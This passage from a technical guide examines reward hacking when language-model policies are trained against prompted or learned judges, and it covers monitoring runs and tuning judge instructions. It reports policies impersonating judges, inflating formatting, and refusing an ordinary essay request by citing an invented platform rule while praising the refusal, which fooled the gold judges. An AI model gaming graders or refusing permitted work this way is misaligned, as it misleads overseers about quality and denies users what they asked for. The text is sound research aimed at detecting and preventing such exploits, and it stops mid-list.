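Recalibrating on new labels would turn 0.9 into 0.41, but an exploit and a good ordinary output would still get the same score.

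### Noise alone doesn't make quality fall

Even a judge without loopholes overrates the outputs it scores highest. Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus random noise, and both have normal distributions with the same variance. Outputs that score 2 points above average are then only 1 point better than average, because half of the excess is lucky noise. For quality $X$ and noise $Z$ with mean zero, the expected quality at score $s$ is

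$$E[X\mid s]=E[X]+(s-E[X])\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

Training that favors high scores therefore improves quality less than it raises the scores, but expected quality still rises with the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula and concludes that ordinary noise can't explain a fall in quality while the score rises. Heavy-tailed noise, the subject of Kwa and colleagues' proof, is an exception.

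Their experiments produced just such a fall. They used trained reward models, which output a number, instead of prompted judges. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and its preferences served as training data for proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When a 1.2-billion-parameter policy trained against a proxy with PPO, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

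$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

This curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. These outputs play the same role as the exploits in the table.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. Its effect was similar to stopping the run earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A builder needs gold scores to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the formula can't replace gold labels in a new run.

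### How the gap opens with prompted judges

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment that comes close to using a frozen, prompted judge's yes-probability as the reward. The policy was a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained on competition-style math problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the policy's favor. This share estimates the judge's probability of accepting the solution, averaged over the reasoning it might produce.

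The reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels also fell steadily. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of outputs after 30% of training and in nearly all outputs after 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single policy learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried.

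A policy can also find a loophole suddenly, after hundreds of uneventful steps. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), Su describes 16 GRPO runs that combined four models with four mixes of rewards. In the one run that went wrong, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference and generated a verdict worth 1 or 0. Around step 400, the policy's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, started rising from about 5% and went on to reach about 95%.

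On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The post does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. The policy had learned to write headers, bullet points and sections titled "Key context". When the judge scored the same answers five times, it marked an average of 33.1% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so repeating its calls would not have exposed the problem.

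Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known loopholes to measure how long policies take to find them. Their reward was a judge's score against a rubric (a list of criteria), plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. Qwen3-4B exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which two measures crossed set thresholds: the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature.

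The features began to spread at different points in training, from step 68 to step 478. On both datasets, features that accompanied good answers early in training spread sooner. Self-praise, which usually accompanied worse answers, began to spread at step 460 on medical questions and step 478 on instruction-following tasks. This fits the exposure explanation, because rewarding good answers also makes their typical features more frequent.

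The quality of the judge affects how many of the policy's new gains are real. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini graded answers with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Every 25 steps, three frontier models from different companies regraded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. On medical questions, all three models at first rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous check, and this share later rose to 65%. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

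The kinds of error hardly changed over training or between judges. The most common error was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Training mostly made the judges' existing mistakes more frequent, so an audit of their early errors could have identified the main types.

### When the checking judge is fooled too

Human labels are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a stronger model as the gold judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy using GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on separate criteria as the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policy's answers to medical questions from outside the training data. This gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Scoring the policy on a random half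 of the criteria at each step reduced the decline. On science questions, the average gold score late in training was 57.4% with this change, compared with 50.4% without it.

Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge can't explain such a divergence, because it would move a whole curve up or down without making one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes.

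Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Only some of these smaller judges reasoned before scoring. The training reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's token probabilities, so it varied continuously, much as a yes-probability does. They trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

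Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the top score of 9 from the training judge while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. For policies trained against judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

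The outputs behind that sharp rise were useless. When a user asked for an essay on habits for success, the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing an invented platform rule. It then wrote a marker for the end of the response and added a note praising the refusal. The researchers found this strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times but could not get it to catch the strategy. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. In the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's outputs over the baseline model's about 90% of the time.

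The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict these outcomes. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Fell |
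| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have acquired its weaknesses, which would explain why outputs that fooled the training judge also fooled the gold judge. The study doesn't test this, but it does show that a rising score from a stronger model doesn't prove that a policy has improved.

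A second judge can also miss a decline in quality because it follows the same incomplete instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from a medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. When three frontier models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, and the trained policy's answers had become more complete but longer and less accurate.

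### Training against a critic

Kenton and colleagues tried to keep the judge reliable by adding an opposing critic. They trained one model both to write solutions and to criticize them, and the judge read the solution and the critique. If six of eight verdicts favored the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for training on the answer key. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the correct labels for much longer. Some of this stability may come from slower training, because the runs with a critic had a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch for solutions.

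The critic exploited the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and won on almost every prompt, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, although the critic still used bold text and exaggerated claims. A builder who adds a critic therefore has a second set of outputs to monitor. The judge's yes-probability after reading a critique could replace the sampled verdicts, but the study did not test this.

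### Yes-probabilities as rewards for images

Image researchers have used yes-probabilities both to evaluate generators and to train them. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced VQAScore, which is the whole-vocabulary probability of "Yes" when a vision-language model is given an image and the prompt "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) adapted VQAScore into a training reward, using the two-way probability instead. The paper's training method relies on differences between images made from the same prompt, so the main test of the reward was how often it ranked the better of two such images higher.

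In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tracked VQAScore during training but did not use it as a reward. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro on four other rewards, and VQAScore did not rise consistently with any of them. For one of these rewards, a fine-tuned vision-language model judged whether the image matched the prompt, and the reward was based on its answer-token probabilities, as in VQAScore. Training raised this reward but lowered measures of visual quality and human preference.

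All four rewards led to distorted or duplicated objects. The researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly defective one. The fine-tuned judge gave both images the same score in 149 of the pairs. In these runs, VQAScore helped show that the other rewards were rising without the images matching the prompt any better. The study doesn't show whether VQAScore would still be informative if a policy were trained to maximize it.

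In *RewardDance*, a ByteDance project, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Seedream-3.0 against a judge's yes-probability. They fine-tuned judges of 1 to 26 billion parameters to say whether a new image was better than a reference image for the same prompt, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. Unlike GRPO, their training method differentiates through the judge. Human evaluators checked whether the images contained the elements in the prompt. Seedream-3.0 scored 74.1 before training, 74.9 after training with the smallest judge, and 84.8 with the largest.

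Wu and colleagues also claim that their large judges resist reward hacking, citing the variance of rewards within a moving window of 1,000 iterations. The variance stayed high with the 26-billion-parameter judge but shrank early with the two smallest. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed into making uniform, high-scoring images.

High variance doesn't show that the high scores are deserved. Suppose that partway through training, the opening example has 500 exploits scored at 0.9 and 500 ordinary outputs scored at 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.30, slightly higher than the 0.29 before training, but every high-scoring output is an exploit. Low variance is ambiguous too. It can come from a policy that solves every problem and deserves its uniformly high scores, or from the reward model, as in the narrow groups that Sun and colleagues studied.

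The standard deviation of the reward over a window of 1,000 iterations also mixes several sources of variation. If the mean reward rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 within the window, the standard deviation is 0.12 even if all images at each step have the same score. Reward variance among outputs for the same prompt is more informative, because it shows whether the policy still produces outputs that the judge scores differently.

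The human ratings support the larger judges more strongly than the variance does. The largest judge was also more accurate than the smallest on image pairs from unfamiliar sources (80.9% compared with 69.1%), and that accuracy alone could explain the better images. The raters assessed only how well the images matched the prompt, so they could have missed distortions like those Hong and colleagues found.

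### Watching a run

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop a run. In all four main runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, it was highest at the last checkpoint or within one check of it, even when the panel's score had peaked long before. A builder needs other measurements, taken at fixed intervals on outputs from the current policy.

Fresh gold labels measure output quality most directly. A practical routine is to set aside 200 prompts, sample new outputs for them every 50 to 100 training steps, and have people label the outputs without seeing the judge's scores. If about half the outputs are good, 200 labels give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent checks has a standard error of 5 points. A single check can therefore miss a decline of several points. It can also miss a rare loophole, since a sample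 of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no examples of a pattern that occurs in 1% of outputs. Labeling extra high-scoring outputs makes exploits easier to find, but the overall estimate must then weight high-scoring and other outputs by their true shares. Persuasive wrong answers may fool the labelers as well as the judge.

The same labels give a reliability curve for each checkpoint. In the opening example, the point at 0.9 drops from 0.90 to 0.41. Using the same bins throughout the run makes the curves comparable, and 100 labels in a bin give a standard error of about 3 percentage points when 90% of its outputs are good. Exploits can still increase without changing the curve if ordinary outputs improve at the same time. If all the ordinary outputs scored 0.9 became good, exploits could grow from 2.5% to 10% of that bin while the point stayed at 0.90. Some prompts also need several labeled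 outputs, to check how the judge ranks outputs for the same prompt.

A second judge from another model family can score many more outputs than people can, perhaps every 20 to 25 steps. Growth in the gap between the two judges' scores matters more than the gap's initial size. The second judge should also compare the overall quality of current outputs with that of the starting policy's outputs, to catch changes in qualities that the judge instruction leaves out. The builder should read outputs on which the judges disagree and some that both score highly, because both judges would have scored the invented-policy refusals highly.

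The builder can track length and format without labels or judge calls, using statistics such as the average length, the most common opening words, and the shares of outputs with headers or comments addressed to a grader. In Su's failed run, 59% of the answers to HotpotQA questions had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. These statistics miss errors of substance, and a change in format can be harmless. To test whether the judge rewards a format, the builder can add it to early outputs and score them again. Su had GPT-4o rewrite the untrained model's SimpleQA answers with more structure, and the share judged correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. GPT-4o was not supposed to change the content, but Su reports no check for whether it added correct facts. Using code to add a fixed template avoids the risk of adding facts.

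A language model can help find changes if it compares outputs from different stages of training. Wang and colleagues found that monitors examining each step separately missed three of the six cases of exploitation. An agent that compared early and late outputs found all six without seeing the hidden rewards. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of one run. The researchers tested it only on runs with a single planted loophole.

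When gold labels are scarce, the policy's own probabilities may indicate when to stop training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures a "self-internalization gap". It samples responses from the policy with the rubric shown, then computes how much less probable those responses are without it. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every main run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The gap can't reveal faults in the rubric itself, and the study did not test it with a single yes-or-no question.

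The builder should fix the stopping rule before the run starts. One workable rule pauses training in either of these cases:

- The share of good outputs is at least 10 points below its best value at two consecutive checks.
- The share of good outputs among those scored around 0.9 has fallen by at least 10 points since the start, with at least 100 labels in that bin.

If the gap between the judges grows or the format changes suddenly, the builder should label extra samples before the next scheduled check. The 10-point threshold is about two standard errors for samples of 200, so detecting smaller declines requires more labels.

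After a stop, the builder returns to the checkpoint with the best gold labels and labels a new sample from it, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, just as a noisy judge overrates its top-scoring outputs. The rule can't detect a decline that the labelers miss, and it may trigger only after a loophole has become common. Checks should continue at the same frequency for the whole run, since Su's policy behaved normally for about 400 steps and one of the planted loopholes took 478 steps to start spreading quickly.

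## Tuning the judge instruction, and whether a policy exploits the result

One inexpensive way to correct a judge is to rewrite its instruction until its answers agree better with human labels. A language model can do the rewriting, which is called instruction search. The policy then trains against a judge that still makes errors under the new instruction, and the search may have introduced some of them.

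### How an instruction search works

The search starts with outputs that people have labeled good or bad. Each round has four steps:

1. The judge scores the labeled outputs under the current instruction.
2. A second model, the rewriter, reads the instruction along with some of the outputs that the judge got wrong, and writes a new version.
3. The judge scores the same outputs under the new version.
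4. The code keeps whichever version agrees better with the labels.

For example, if a judge keeps accepting math solutions that skip a step, the rewriter might add a sentence telling the judge to answer "No" when a step is missing.

GEPA, a common search program, keeps a pool of instructions because a loop that improves only one can get stuck. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes how it works. GEPA tests one instruction from the pool on a small batch of examples, and the rewriter reads the results and revises the instruction. If the revision does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool. To choose what to revise next, GEPA draws from the instructions that have the top score on at least one validation example, favoring those with the top score on more examples. This keeps the search from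 using its whole budget on one instruction that scored well early.

A search for a judge instruction to use with a yes-probability reward should compare instructions by how well the judge ranks outputs to the same prompt. Agreement with labels isn't quite the right objective. Telling a generous judge to be stricter can raise its accuracy, but group normalization cancels any shift in log-odds that is the same for every output. The searches described below all optimized verdicts or ratings rather than this ranking.

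### Two ways to overfit

A tuned instruction can overfit the labeled outputs used to tune it and do worse on other outputs from the same policy. It can also fit the kind of outputs the policy wrote before training and fail when training changes them. Testing the instruction on newly labeled outputs from the starting policy reveals only the first problem.

The first problem arises even if the rewriter contributes nothing. Suppose a search tries 100 instructions that are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and measures each one on 50 labels. Chance gives each measurement a standard deviation of

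$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}\approx0.057$$

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning instruction will look about 14 percentage points better than it is. An exact binomial calculation gives 13 points, for a measured accuracy of about 93%. The whole apparent gain here is due to selection bias.

Real candidates are less independent, because they share much of their wording and make many of the same mistakes. If the measurement errors of any two candidates have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 7 points. More labels also reduce the bias, to about 4.5 points with 500 labels and independent candidates.

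The calculation treats the candidate instructions as random, but a rewriter sees the errors and can write a rule that fixes just one of them. Such a rule raises the score on the labels used in the search but may not help on others. Measuring the chosen instruction once on labels that the search never used addresses both problems.

Some tuned judges seem to improve on more than their tuning examples. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) split records of AI agents at work into development and test halves, then used GEPA to tune judges that look for errors in such records. On programming tasks, the tuned judges found 83.1% of human-annotated errors of logical consistency, up from 49.8% with handwritten prompts, and 84.7% of errors in using tools, up from 55.5%. A judge that missed fewer errors would reward fewer bad outputs. But this measure ignores false alarms,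 so a judge that flagged everything would score 100%. The dataset also had only 31 records.

Label sets of this size are common. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) used 20 labeled answers to tune a judge at AstraZeneca and 10 others to check it. They added labeled examples to the prompt without rewording the instruction, and agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With four ratings per answer, that gain is equivalent to a net improvement of one step on each of five ratings.

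### What happens when the outputs change

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested the second kind of overfitting without training a policy. Judges rated a stream of 500 customer-service conversation turns from 1 to 5, and a search program periodically retuned the prompt on the human ratings seen so far. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of ratings. The next scheduled search came at turn 265, so the judges rated about 50 turns with a prompt tuned on the old mix.

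The table shows how much tuning reduced the judge's average error compared with the starting prompt. Each figure is the median over three streams that began with mostly low-rated conversations.

| Judge and what the search changed | Before the shift | Right after it | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric | 54% | −8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, instruction and examples | 51% | 21% | 27% |
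| Gemma 4, rubric | 59% | −11% | 39% |
| Gemma 4, examples only | 40% | 40% | 32% |

The rewritten rubrics helped most before the shift, but right after it they did worse than the untuned prompt. The Gemma judge's error tripled, from 0.34 to 1.04 points on the five-point scale. Gemma's error with selected examples hardly changed, though a similar method had helped the GPT judge little even before the shift. Retuning restored much of the lost advantage, but usually not all of it.

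Kleinkop and colleagues say that this pattern fits overspecialized prompts but doesn't prove that overfitting caused it. They created their shift by resampling existing conversations, whereas a policy in training moves toward outputs that the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. The effect could therefore be worse when the judge's score is the reward.

### Six rounds of tuning a code judge

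Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running instruction searches in production. In one search, a judge rated source-code repositories from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instruction. With the tuned instruction, the judge matched the reference rating exactly for 80% of the repositories in the tuning subset, but for only 51.9% of all 54.

The subset is part of the 54, so agreement on the other repositories must have been lower still. The paper gives the subset's size as 15 in some places and 10 in another. If the size was 15, the judge matched 12 in the subset and 16 of the other 39 (41%). If it was 10, the judge matched 8 in the subset and 20 of the other 44 (45%).

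Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the repositories, and a model calibrated to their ratings labeled the other 39. If the tuning subset was those 15, the comparison also switches from mostly human to mostly model labels.

Wahi also lists the results of six rounds on all 54 repositories:

| Round | Instruction | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
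| 1 | Starting rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Verification steps | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale written before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rewrites of the rubric's content did not improve agreement. The last change kept the rubric unchanged and only made the judge write its rationale before its score. Agreement rose by 9.3 points, or five repositories, from round 5, which had the lowest agreement of the six rounds. The gain over the starting rubric was three repositories. Rerunning an unchanged test typically changed the result by at most one case, so the improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

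That change is also awkward for a yes-probability reward, because reasoning first pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1.

In an earlier version of the search, the rewriter replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's answers no longer contained any ratings. The parsing code silently recorded a 3 for each missing rating. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search kept the empty instruction. A person caught the problem while reading the prompt.

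The same thing could happen with token probabilities, even without a parser failure. The code can always look up the logits for "Yes" and "No", so a meaningless instruction still produces a score between 0 and 1. A search should reject any instruction under which "Yes" and "No" together receive little probability, and someone should read the winning instruction before training starts.

### Demo2Reward: training robots against a tuned instruction

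None of these studies trained a policy against the tuned judge. The most direct test of that comes from robotics. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) introduces Demo2Reward, which tunes the judge's instruction before training the policy and then keeps it fixed. The judge, a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-8B, sees five frames from a video of the robot's attempt and answers 1 for complete or 0 for incomplete. It always gives its most probable answer, which the policy receives as its reward at the end of each attempt.

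An untuned instruction can make this reward useless. In one run, a simulated robot had to put a nut on a peg, and the judge gave a verdict at every time step. The judge's rewards rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

For each simulated task, the researchers tuned the instruction on three demonstrations of the task done correctly. They cut each recording off at every time step, so a 100-step demonstration became 100 clips, each labeled by whether the task was complete at that point. The rewriter received the current instruction, its error rates, one labeled demonstration and five attempts that the judge had misjudged. The search maximized

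$$\text{true-negative rate}+0.01\times\text{true-positive rate}$$

The true-negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and the true-positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Because the true-positive rate has a small weight, the score depends almost entirely on avoiding false positives. An instruction that makes the judge reject every clip scores 1.00, while one that makes it accept every finished clip and 2% of the unfinished ones scores 0.99. Searches that reached an instruction rejecting everything rarely recovered, so the researchers ran ten searches of 100 steps for each task and kept the best result.

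The paper reports error rates before and after tuning for four tasks:

| Task | False positives before | False positives after | True positives before | True positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

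These rates come from the same clips that the search used. The search compared up to 1,000 instructions on only three demonstrations. Neighboring clips are almost identical, so the clips carry much less information than the same number of separate attempts. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that the judge would make no false positives on new attempts.

Policies trained with the tuned instructions still did better. On four MetaWorld benchmark tasks, tuning raised success rates by up to 40%. When the robot had to push a mug under a coffee machine, the policy came close to one trained on the true reward. Tuning also helped on two tasks from another simulator, including the square nut, where the judge recognized only 6.7% of finished clips. For a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the researchers tuned the instruction using ten demonstrations. After about 100 attempts, the success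 rate was 20% higher than with the untuned instruction and matched that of a policy trained on the true reward.

It may seem odd that a judge that misses so many successes can train a better policy. If a share $s$ of attempts succeed, the mean reward is

$$\text{FPR}\,(1-s)+\text{TPR}\,s$$

where FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates. With the rates for the can task, going from no successes to all successes raises the mean reward by 0.74 under the original instruction and by 0.69 under the tuned one. By this measure, the original instruction gives slightly more information.

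But this calculation assumes that false positives are spread evenly over failed attempts. The untuned judge often reported success as soon as the robot had picked up the can, so a policy that learned only to pick it up could collect many rewards without the harder step of placing it. Missed successes slow learning, but they don't reward the wrong behavior. This supports an objective that mainly penalizes false positives, as long as the judge still recognizes some successes.

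### A better judge or a fit to its quirks

The policy results suggest that tuning made the judge harder to exploit. The untuned judge's most damaging error was accepting unfinished attempts, and the search targeted that error. The tuned instructions also matched or beat the untuned ones with a second learning algorithm. When the researchers repeated the search for two tasks, it produced different instructions, but policies trained with them reached similar success rates.

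The wording of the instructions suggests that the search fitted the judge's quirks. One instruction calls a blue stick red because the judge perceives it as red. Another requires a green dot near the coffee machine. An alternative instruction for closing a box with its cover doesn't mention the cover, and has the judge check only whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top. These cues coincide with success in the demonstrations, but a policy might learn to produce them without completing the task.

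Both readings can be true, because a description that matches the judge's perception may also make its verdicts more accurate. On these tasks, the policies evidently didn't exploit the odd cues enough to cancel the benefit of tuning. The researchers warn that an instruction could overfit if lighting or camera angles change between the demonstrations and training.

The setup also made exploitation less likely than it would be for a language model. Both learning algorithms used the demonstrations during training. One could choose an action from a policy that imitated them, and the other drew half of every training batch from them. This probably kept the robots close to behavior on which the search had tested the judge. A language model that samples freely for hundreds of steps has more chances to produce behavior the search never covered. The search included no attempts that looked finished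 but weren't, though, because all the negative examples were unfinished stages of successful attempts.

Comparing the tuned judge's verdicts on the trained policies' attempts with whether those attempts actually succeeded would give more direct evidence, but the paper gives error rates only for the demonstrations. It also used only binary rewards, and a judge could reject every unfinished attempt and still give some a much higher yes-probability than others.

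Gumbsch and colleagues also tried asking the judge to explain its verdict, showing it an example of success and giving it the full video. On the two tasks they tested, all three led to worse policies than the short, untuned prompt. Wahi, in contrast, found that writing a rationale first helped, though the judges and tasks were very different. The effect of such changes has to be tested for each judge.

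### Revising the instruction during training

A tuned instruction that fits old outputs can be tuned again on new ones. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with fixed instructions. The study used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write essays, with ratings generated by a judge as the reward. One fixed instruction was plain, one was written by experts, and one was tuned automatically before training. In the remaining runs, another model rewrote the instruction every ten batches after reading recent essays and their scores. GPT-4o compared the final essays and preferred those from the policies trained with changing instructions over those from all the baselines.

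Rewriting the instructions also changed the scale of the reward. The instructions gained more criteria and wider point ranges during training, and PPO used the raw totals. Some of the benefit could therefore come from larger or more finely graded rewards instead of better judgments. The final comparison relied on GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether human readers would agree.

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) held more of the setup constant by training policies for writing and role-play with the same GRPO code, data and judge model. Some runs kept a fixed rubric, while others started from the same reward and let a model revise it every five steps. The code scored the same recent outputs with the old and new versions, and adopted the new one only if it corrected the targeted failure and preserved useful differences between outputs. All three evaluating models gave the highest scores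 to the policies trained on the evolving reward. But the revisions could also change how the code combined scores or applied penalties, so rewording alone may not explain the gain.

A builder can also keep the main reward and add corrections to it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read outputs during training and write penalties for bad behavior that the reward model seemed to favor. A judge then applied the penalties to every output. When they trained with the reward model alone, its score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and led to better results. The penalties still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the behaviors they had found.

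Another option is to create the exploits before training. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with rubrics that a model had written for individual medical tasks. For each task, a model wrote an answer meant to satisfy the rubric while being as useless as possible. It also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer didn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the model repaired the rubric, at most twice, by adding only criteria that favored the honest answer. Nearly 99% of the original rubrics could be exploited this way.

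Policies trained with the full method scored 10.9 points higher on a benchmark of physician-written tasks than policies trained on the unrepaired rubrics, or 12.4 points higher with a larger model. Besides the attacks, the method used feedback from training to improve how the model wrote new tasks and rubrics. A version with this feedback but no attacks scored 2.7 points lower than the full method, so most of the gain didn't come from the attacks.

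These studies support including exploits and recent outputs in the search material. For a yes-or-no judge, that could mean adding examples of known loopholes to the labeled set as bad outputs and giving more weight to loopholes with high exposure. None of the four studies tested a single yes-or-no instruction tuned on human labels, and none used the two-way yes-probability as its reward.

### Tuning the policy's prompt instead

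The same search programs that tune the judge's instruction to match labels can also tune the policy's prompt to raise the judge's score. Reinforcement learning optimizes for that score too, so tuning the policy's prompt can exploit the judge in the same way.

Wahi saw this happen with an agent that reviewed contracts. A judge compared the agent's explanations with human ones and weighted certain terms heavily. The search rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with standard text full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. Separately, a wrong label marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant, which led the search to delete the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt.

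Exploits are easier to find in a prompt than in a model's parameters. Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to tune prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one task, the model had to link words through common phrases and then list possible faults in its answer. A judge read the whole response, so admitting faults lowered the score. Prompts that led to frequent hacking usually described the strategy plainly, for example by telling the model to assert that every link was valid. A monitor that read these prompts detected the hacking more often than one that read the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning.

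The researchers then had another model delete the passages that described the exploit, which lowered the proxy reward and raised the true reward. The test conditions were somewhat favorable, because the deleting model was told which exploit to look for. The researchers also explicitly instructed the rewriter to look for exploits in most of the searches, and they chose tasks where hacking required no written reasoning.

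This suggests that a builder can check a judge for exploits before a training run by tuning the policy's prompt against it for a few hundred outputs and reading the tuned prompt. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA to converge on these tasks. An exploit that appears in the tuned prompt is worth fixing, but finding none doesn't show that the judge can't be exploited, because reinforcement learning may find patterns that a rewriter can't put into words.

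The two methods also can't be ranked by how far they move the policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses theory and published results to compare changing parameters, changing prompts and selecting among several outputs. A method that moves the policy further can reach larger errors in the judge, but it might also move the policy in a direction where the judge is accurate. A small change can be enough if the exploit is already fairly common. For example, if 1% of outputs contain an exploit, a policy can switch to producing only those outputs at a KL divergence of $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats.

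### A test of tuned instructions

Whether tuning the instruction helps or hurts a language-model policy is still an open question. An experiment could answer it by training the same starting policy with the same frozen judge under three conditions:

- a plain instruction, fixed for the whole run
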